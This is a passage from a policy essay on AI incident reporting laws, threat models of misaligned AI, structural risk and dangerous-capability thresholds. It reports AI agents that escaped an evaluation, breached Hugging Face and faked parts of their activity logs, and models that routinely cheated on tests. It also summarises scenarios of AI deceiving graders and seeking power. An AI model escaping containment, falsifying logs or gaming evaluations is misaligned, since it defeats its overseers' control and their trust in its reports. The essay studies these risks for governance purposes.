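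|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm that the system directly or indirectly led to | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The same definition of a serious incident | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis, under a voluntary code | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | None beyond a short description | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
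| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same four kinds | Little more than a short description | 72 hours |

### "Directly or indirectly" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
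- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the causal link as a but-for test, which is met if the harm probably would not have happened without the malfunction. The guidance also gives examples of indirect causation. In one, a system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor who relies on that reading makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

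In each example, the chain starts with the system's output and leads through somebody's decision to the harm. The examples don't cover why the hospital bought the system or why nobody tested it. The word "indirectly" therefore makes more harms reportable without requiring companies to look at earlier causes.

The guidance also excludes harm from unexpected errors by users. A company could try to apply this exclusion to an inattentive operator like the one in the Uber crash, though the research on automation complacency makes such inattention easy to foresee.

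Companies report in two stages. They have 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it involves critical infrastructure or widespread harm across EU countries. The first report can be incomplete. In the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, the company first describes what went wrong with the system, the effects and the "likely causality". The final report has one box for possible root causes and causative factors. The form has no prompts about staffing, management or earlier warnings, but it includes a question on whether the company has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.

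The company must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful, but it applies only after a serious incident. OpenAI erased its agents' first message board several days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so even a similar rule for general-purpose models would probably not have saved that evidence.

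These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### General-purpose models

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets out what a report should contain. The first report should include the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident, and a root cause analysis can follow. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that this analysis must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors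 that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards.

This is the most demanding causal account in any of these laws. For the Hugging Face breach, it should cover the unsolved tasks and probably the monitors that were not running. It less clearly covers the advice in June to let the run continue, or the restart in July, because the analysis centres on why the model produced its outputs. A thorough investigator would include both decisions, but a cautious company lawyer could justify omitting them.

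It is also unclear which incidents must be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, and that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach at all, since it caused no death, injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact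 with the company.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
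|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

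An earlier draft required developers to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* traced the condition of injury or death to an amendment of 5 September 2025, a week before the bill passed. The committee described such changes as a response to the bill's opponents. Under the final text, a developer whose dangerous model's weights are stolen does not have to report the theft under the first category until someone is injured or killed.

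A developer that must report an incident under SB 53 has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain why the incident happened. Other parts of SB 53 cover some enabling conditions by requiring large developers to publish how their internal governance works and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But the incident report does not have to connect a particular failure to those arrangements.

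### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the four kinds are easy to rule out, because the breach injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit this behaviour, since it tested hacking on assigned targets. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk,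 because an intrusion with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

The case for deception became stronger after the state had given its answer. On 26 August, the outside investigators published evidence that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a trigger is circular. A report is meant to help officials find out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous the deception was, but the developer has to report only if both are already established.

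New York and Illinois will have the same problem when their laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act originally also covered some incidents that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could reveal enabling conditions even when no incident has occurred.

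### What a harm trigger leaves out

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and near misses are much more common than harms. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

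These events often involve the same enabling conditions as the harms. OpenAI had two warnings, in May and June, before the breach of Hugging Face. A reporting trigger tied to realised harm would have excluded both.

Near misses also provide the comparison that a list of harms lacks. Suppose a regulator has 12 reports of agents that escaped a sandbox and did damage, and monitoring was off in 10 of them. The regulator might reasonably suspect the missing monitoring, but the 12 reports fit two very different situations:

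| | Damage after unmonitored escapes | Damage after monitored escapes | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring helps | 10 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 5 |
| Monitoring makes no difference | 10 of 1,000 | 2 of 200 | 1 |

Only the harmless escapes distinguish the two. In practice the comparison would be biased, because companies are less likely to notice a harmless escape when monitoring is off. The regulator would therefore count too few of these unmonitored escapes and overestimate how much monitoring helps. It would also learn only whether monitoring stops escapes from doing damage, not what makes agents escape.

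In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied their own reporting criteria to ten incidents and compared the results with existing laws. They found that the deception clause in SB 53 was the only current trigger that clearly did not require confirmed harm, and that laws built around single events miss ongoing harms with no clear beginning. One example is psychological harm from chatbots, where the but-for test cannot be answered for any one conversation. Their criteria include near misses but still excluded a case in which a credible warning was not escalated, so a law that covers near misses may still fail to catch this kind of failure.

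### How aviation collects near misses

Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the identifying details and looks for patterns. It doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than 2 million reports, and they have revealed hazards that no other source did.

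Investigation is separate from reporting. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, has no regulatory power and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of serious near misses. Investigators can therefore examine a crew's fatigue or an airline's training before anyone has died.

Copying this model may not work. American railways have a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. They compete fiercely, their products cause harm in many industries, and they have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. But employees at AI companies do see things that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite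 a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that used the Hugging Face breach to argue for stronger laws in the American states and the EU. It recommends that governments:

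1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
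7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would probably have made OpenAI's warning in May reportable, and the fifth could have saved the first message board. The third matters most for enabling conditions, as long as the company does not set the scope. OpenAI's outside investigators were independent, but they had agreed not to examine how the company responded.

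It is much less certain that a report in May would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's staff had the information and did not stop the agents. A state official reading a short description of an improvised message board would probably not have understood its importance either. Mandatory reporting might still have helped if it had forced a senior manager at OpenAI to read about the board and decide what to do.

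Some evidence suggests that reporting mandates can prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. The researcher could not be sure why, but companies may have become more careful because they had to report.

### Burden, vagueness and legal exposure

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than regulators can handle. The Commission gives this reason in its draft guidance for restricting the duty to serious incidents, and the concern is stronger for near misses. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a law that counted every attempt would produce an enormous number of reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for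 ongoing harms, modelled on how banks monitor fraud losses and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. That could work well for routine cheating, because a sudden rise is more informative than any single attempt.

Duties to report causes can also be too vague to enforce. The search for a "root cause" has no natural stopping point, so a company that doesn't question its own deployment decisions can truthfully report that the model malfunctioned. American carmakers exploited similarly unclear rules about safety defects. Wei and Heim describe one that denied a problem was related to safety and later recalled cars because of it. Specific questions would be harder to evade. Arnold and Llerena would ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, how well it had secured the test environment, and how long it took to respond.

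The hardest objection to answer is that companies will be less candid if their reports can be used against them. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some companies keep fewer records for the same reason. To reassure companies, the Commission's draft form states that a report is not a conclusion that the system caused the harm, but this does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

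Legal exposure probably distorts accounts of enabling conditions more than accounts of mechanisms. A company can often describe a software fault without admitting negligence, but a statement that managers ignored two warnings comes close to an admission. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and GovAI therefore both favour safe harbours from liability. A broad safe harbour could leave victims without evidence they need, but a narrower one could keep the report out of court while letting claimants obtain the original logs and emails.

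## Enabling conditions in catastrophic threat models and risk frameworks

Reporting laws deal with past events, but the worst harms that researchers fear from AI have not happened. Researchers describe these harms in advance with *threat models*, which are accounts of how a particular catastrophe could come about. Many threat models concern an *existential catastrophe*, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Their writers have no accident to investigate, so they choose which conditions to explain and which to assume.

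### What a threat model contains

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton and colleagues on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed ten threat models of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. They sorted the models by the technical cause of the misalignment and how it leads to catastrophe.

There are two technical causes, and a threat model can involve both:

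- *specification gaming*: the feedback in training is bad, so it rewards behaviour nobody wanted, as when an OpenAI agent earned a high reward for copying a software library it was supposed to recreate
- *goal misgeneralisation*: the feedback is good, but in unfamiliar situations the system competently pursues some other goal

In eight of the ten models, the path is power-seeking. The AI system acquires power because power helps with almost any goal, and humans eventually lose control. In the other two, many AI systems that society depends on and can't easily switch off interact in harmful ways. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged they had not analysed this second path much.

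Their longer companion piece, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises each model. The most detailed is by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. In her story, a company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns to look safe to the people who grade it and becomes good at planning towards long-term goals. It then works out that it is an AI in training, behaves well while humans are in control, and seeks power once their control weakens.

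Cotra makes one technical assumption, that this kind of training can produce extremely capable models, and two about companies, that they race to build such models and that they take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. The two about companies are enabling conditions, and the scenario depends on both. The lack of precautions lets the company train a model that merely looks safe, and the race explains why early warnings don't stop the company.

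The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to one enabling condition, that people will have strong incentives to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems. He divided the argument for catastrophe into six claims, including this one, and multiplied their probabilities to get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. If any claim were impossible, the product would be zero, so in his calculation the incentives are as necessary as misalignment.

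Threat models therefore do include enabling conditions, but they usually explain the mechanism in far more detail. A consensus model, also by DeepMind's safety team, describes the training method, the source of the wrong goal and the likely deception. It covers society's part in two short points: important people won't understand the danger and will respond inadequately to warnings, and it may be unclear who controls AI development. That coverage looks too brief after the Hugging Face breach, which followed two warnings inside OpenAI.

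Kenton and colleagues' emphasis suits their purpose, which was to help researchers choose technical projects. They deliberately left out catastrophes caused mainly by poor human decisions about how to use AI. Someone who designs training methods can do something about bad feedback but very little about competition between companies. The review is less useful to a government setting its priorities, because it lists the conditions a government could change mostly as assumptions.

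### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, as analysts mostly did at the time, directs attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. Policies then tend to target that step too, through better engineering or punishment. The paper proposes adding a structural perspective, which looks further back in the chain at how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the use of AI.

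Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by what each would change. Someone worried about misuse asks what would happen if the malicious person had different motives or no access, and someone worried about accidents asks what would happen if the engineer were more careful. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, as with Smith and Jones, the criminals whose organisation had others ready to replace them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

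Nuclear deterrence is one example of how AI could change incentives. A country that could survive a first strike and retaliate has little reason to attack early in a crisis. If AI helped a rival find its hidden missiles, the country might fear losing them and strike first. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without malfunctioning, and perhaps without playing any part in the fighting.

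Readers soon began to treat "structural" as a third category of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that it is better seen as a way of looking at any risk. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how important incentives are to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. This is consistent with how attributable fractions work, since removing either of two causes can prevent the same case.

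### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study natural disasters already had a vocabulary for this problem. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, brought it to existential risk with the formula

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The *hazard* is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. *Vulnerability* is a weakness in the affected society, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. *Exposure* is the contact between the two, which here means that the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. A strong earthquake under an empty desert poses little risk because nothing vulnerable is exposed to it.

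In the Hugging Face breach, the hazard was agents that looked for ways around their restrictions. Exposed credentials and software flaws made the company vulnerable, and the exposure came from a shared server that gave the agents a route to the internet. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, halving any one of them halves the risk, and eliminating one eliminates the risk. The terms have no agreed units, so the arithmetic isn't literal, but it shows that someone who can't reduce a hazard may still be able to reduce the risk.

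Liu and colleagues then sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

| Type | How it arises | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From human existence itself | Dependence on food, water and air |
| Passive | By omission | No effective global institutions for managing crises |
| Active | By negligence | Security flaws in computer chips used everywhere |
| Intentional | On purpose | Software flaws that intelligence services leave unrepaired so that they can exploit them |

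Law can do nothing about the first type and progressively more about the others. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical remedy can do harm if politicians use it as an excuse to avoid harder changes. Their example is subsidies for technical AI safety research, although they accept that technical solutions may be indispensable.

They concede an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. People who think superintelligent AI belongs in that group have good reason to concentrate on the mechanism. If it could defeat any defence, sturdier institutions would not help much once it existed, though they could still affect whether anyone built it and how carefully.

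### Catastrophes with no decisive moment

Most threat models lead up to an event, such as a takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must by definition be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and describes an accumulative view alongside it. On the accumulative view, harms that are not existential in themselves, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, build up until society passes a critical threshold. A shock that society would once have survived can then bring it down. An account that begins with this shock, the proximate mechanism, misses most of the causes.

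Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote one of the two threat models in the DeepMind review in which catastrophe comes about through many systems. In his scenario, some companies automate their management and drive out competitors that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and regulators can no longer follow what they do. People depend on the companies for basic goods, so they can't shut them down. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The outcome doesn't depend on which company or kind of job is automated first, because competition pushes the rest to automate too.

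Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if they keep their votes and legal rights. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies enriched by automation use their money to influence the state. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

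The main disagreement is about whether these outcomes would still happen if the technical problem were solved. Some readers of Critch's story replied that it would no longer end in extinction if each AI system reliably did what its users wanted, because people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger and act. The counterargument is that seeing the danger isn't enough, because any company or country that held back would fall behind the others. Who is right probably depends on whether competitors can make agreements that hold, and reliable AI might make that easier by helping to verify them. If they can't, people could still lose control even if the mechanism in most threat models were fixed.

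### Ord's existential risk factors

Ord defined catastrophe by a decisive moment, but he also gave the most precise way to measure the conditions behind one. *The Precipice* (2020) calls anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe an *existential risk factor*, with war between great powers as the main example. Such a war might not kill everyone itself, but it could lead countries to develop worse weapons and stop cooperating against other dangers.

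Let *X* be an existential catastrophe within some period, such as a century, and let *f* be the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is

Pr(*X*, given *f* at its present level) − Pr(*X*, given *f* at its lowest level).

Suppose the factor is racing between AI developers, and that at most one of three catastrophes can occur this century. All the numbers here are invented:

| Catastrophe | Probability with racing as it is now | Probability with racing at its lowest |
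|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | 6% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 10% | 6% |

Racing contributes 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points, as much as the present risks of the pandemic and the nuclear war combined. A list of mechanisms would not show this contribution because racing is not on it.

Dividing the contribution by the total risk gives an attributable fraction of 4/10, or 40 percent. The epidemiologists' formula gives the same answer. The relative risk is 10/6, or about 1.67, and (1.67 − 1)/1.67 is 0.4.

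Contributions can also add up to more than the total, as in Rothman's causal pies. Suppose that perfect methods of controlling AI would remove the whole 6 percent risk from escape and 1 point of the pandemic risk, because models could no longer help an attacker. Poor control methods then contribute 7 points. Adding the 4 points from racing gives 11, which exceeds the total risk of 10 because some catastrophes need both the race and the poor methods. A government that could fix only one would do better to fix the control methods, unless slowing the race was much cheaper or more feasible.

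Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and guessed that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight. By these estimates, the possibility of great-power war is a risk factor that contributes about 1.7 percentage points, far more than he estimated for all natural risks combined.

However, these are judgements, because nobody has observed even one existential catastrophe, let alone a similar world without great-power rivalry. Epidemiologists, by contrast, estimate an attributable fraction from thousands of cases. The "lowest level" is also ambiguous. Eliminating racing may not be possible, in which case a policymaker needs to know how much a modest reduction would achieve. The measure also misses harm that a factor only brings forward, a weakness that Greenland and Robins criticised in the attributable fraction.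 For example, if racing moved a catastrophe from 2090 to 2060, its contribution over the century would be zero.

### How much the frameworks leave out

The AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that Slattery and colleagues drew from published documents, provides the broadest evidence on neglect. Of the risks they could classify by cause, AI was the main cause of 42 percent and humans of 38 percent. Intentional and unintentional causes each made up 35 percent. By timing, 62 percent arose after deployment and only 13 percent before it, while the rest spanned both or were unclear.

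The figures on timing are the most suggestive, since many enabling conditions are decisions that a company makes before release. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may hide dangers that arise during development. The 38 percent figure for humans is less informative, because the category groups terrorists with negligent regulators.

More than three quarters of the documents cover socioeconomic and environmental harms, the domain that includes competitive dynamics and governance failure, and about as many cover the safety and failures of AI systems, so neither subject seems neglected. In the incident data, almost no incidents fall in the socioeconomic domain. People who list risks in advance seem much more willing to name social conditions than people who label news stories, though the domain also includes job losses and energy use, which are harms rather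 than conditions. Only 7 percent of the documents cover risk from several AI systems interacting, which is a real gap.

The Repository also doesn't show how much attention enabling conditions receive in the literature as a whole. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that discussed the sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. They also discarded 87 entries that did not meet their definition of a risk, such as one headed "Governance - Regulation" that did not explain how regulation was a risk. These were reasonable choices for a catalogue of risks, but they left some of the writing on enabling conditions out of the counts.

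Some frameworks openly exclude certain enabling conditions. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for India, counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. It excludes labour disruption, digital addiction and similar systemic risks, while calling them some of "the most existential threats posed by AI". This test covers missing safeguards inside a system, such as the filter that Grok lacked, but not the Dutch repayment rule, which no new version of the risk-scoring model could have changed.

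### Systemic risk in two European laws

The most consequential case is the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the Act ties systemic risk too closely to what a model can do. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice for these models specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

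The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system will break down, not just one part. A bank failure is systemic if it brings down other banks, however simple the first bank was. By that standard, a basic model that thousands of employers use to reject applicants could pose a systemic risk. It does not under the reading of the Act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, which counts a risk only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. That reading excludes any risk that is equally high in all models, much as a study of Geoffrey Rose's imaginary population, in which everyone smokes, would miss smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

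A model can also lose its classification when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. A threshold that companies can check in advance has obvious advantages. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may want to burden only the largest developers, but they object to presenting that choice as a definition of risk.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the reach-based approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess, among other things, how the design of their recommendation systems could contribute to harm, whether or not the technology is advanced. Hacker and colleagues would extend this approach by asking whether a model is widely used on its own, fails in the same way as other models, or is built into a platform or a public institution. They call Grok's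 sexualised images on X a nearly perfect example of the risk from combining a model with a platform.

*What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster agency that identifies ten of 302 hazards as having particular potential to escalate into global catastrophe. The report defines that potential by how a hazard combines with vulnerabilities and exposures, so an analyst cannot assess it from the hazard alone.

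### Are structural accounts too vague?

Critics of these approaches say that one can blame "structure" for anything and that nobody can refute such a claim with evidence or act on it. The Uber crash partly supports them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it as their main example of structural causes, writing that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared the car would compare badly with competitors' cars. The NTSB's final report, published nine months later, instead gave technical reasons, namely false alarms and conflicts between the two braking systems. Commercial pressure may well explain why Uber tested a car with those problems, but a structural claim is hard to test if one can keep it so easily after losing the main evidence for it.

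The central claim of the structural perspective is that changing one actor will leave the risk about the same, but this is only sometimes true. Activity on other forums rose after Mr. Deepfakes closed, as the claim predicts. But when X restricted Grok, the other leading websites were far too small to replace it, so a change by one company probably removed most of the public images.

Claims about the whole world are much harder to check. Researchers can train a hundred models and see how many cheat, but they can't rerun the AI industry without competition. Mechanism-centred threat models have the advantage of being easier to test, although in 2022 Kenton and colleagues listed limited evidence as a weakness of several of them.

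Regulators face a similar difficulty. Hacker and colleagues cite work showing that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each model systemic risk legitimately and still reach incompatible results, with no principled way to choose between them. They propose four criteria of their own: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade. These criteria narrow the disagreement but don't settle it, because someone still has to set a threshold for each.

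Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a different worry in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents. A company could certainly use the word to avoid blame. Liu and colleagues' typology partly addresses this, because it links vulnerabilities to omission, negligence and intention, for which someone can be held responsible.

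Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) concede in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* that they cannot offer a technical road map for action, but their example is fairly concrete. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that maize yields will fall by 20 percent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. The direct loss is only 2 percent of world production, but if traders and governments see the forecast early, hoarding and export bans could raise prices for hundreds of millions of people who already struggle to afford food. A better forecasting model would not help, but the developer could control who receives the forecast and coordinate with the bodies that monitor food prices.

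Many enabling conditions are even easier to change than that. Uber put a second person back in each car, and the Dutch government ended the all-or-nothing rule by decree. The objection is stronger for competition between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a national legislature can change companies' incentives through regulation and liability, but no higher authority can do the same for states. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as evidence that states can sometimes agree anyway. An agreement on AI would probably be harder to reach, because countries expect much larger military and economic gains from AI than they did from those chemicals.

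## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the thresholds built on them

AI companies turn some of these threat models into dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. The tests take place before anyone has been hurt, which is the best time to change a dangerous condition. But they mostly examine the model, while much of the danger may depend on who uses it and where.

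### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. The developer starts with a feared harm, such as an attack as deadly as a pandemic, and asks what currently prevents it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, treats scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The developer therefore tests whether a model can supply that expertise. Testers give the model questions that specialists find hard, or compare how well people do with and without its help. They usually test a version that doesn't refuse, because an attacker might get around the refusals.

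The developer then compares the results with a threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one covers models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing new weapons. Anthropic's safeguards at the lower threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, a search for ways around those filters, and protection against model theft.

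OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability include being able to measure it, so a danger that comes mostly from a model's surroundings is unlikely to qualify. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind has a similar system of "critical capability levels".

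In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. That is weaker than a finding that Astra had them. Tests are much better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it. A model that fails at the simple steps of an attack almost certainly can't carry out the whole attack, but one that passes every step in a laboratory may still fail against a real target. As models improve, companies run out of tests that the models fail, so they have to rely more on judgement.

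### How much the thresholds cover besides the model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds of leading developers. The table combines three of these with two from Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | Tools and access | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Not specified | Not specified |
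| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Organisations that rely on it heavily | Extensive access to sensitive assets | Not specified |
| OpenAI: critical cyber capability | Nobody, or someone who gives only a high-level goal | Tools, in one of two versions | Hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 (version 3.0) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon: critical cyber capability | A moderately skilled attacker | Not specified | Not specified |

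Google DeepMind's wording is broader than the table suggests. It covers models that give enough help with cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Estimating expected harm requires assumptions about how many people will attack and how well their targets can resist, but the threshold doesn't specify any. Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection with empirical evidence. Meta is an exception in their review because it starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud.

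Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings departs furthest from a pure capability test. It applies to AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access, and have a *moderate* capacity for subterfuge. A model could cross it without improving if a company or government relied on it more and gave it more access. Anthropic accordingly heads this part of its policy "capability or usage threshold".

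A threshold based on how much a model helps an attacker also needs a baseline. Amazon asks what a model adds beyond other publicly available research or tools. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, just as the estimated effect of a chatbot depends on whether the alternative is no chatbot or a safer one. Suppose five companies in turn release models that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent over the last. Each could truthfully report a small increase over what was already public, but together they would have multiplied the chance by about 2.5 (1.2⁵). A fixed baseline captures the whole increase, but it doesn't show how much difference one more release would make, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to release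 a model.

The threshold for automated AI research depends even less on testing a single model. One way Anthropic can cross it is if the company observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double. If a normal year's work makes training 9 times as effective, through more computing power and better methods, a year at double pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic therefore has to judge the cause of the doubling before it can say whether it has crossed the threshold this way.

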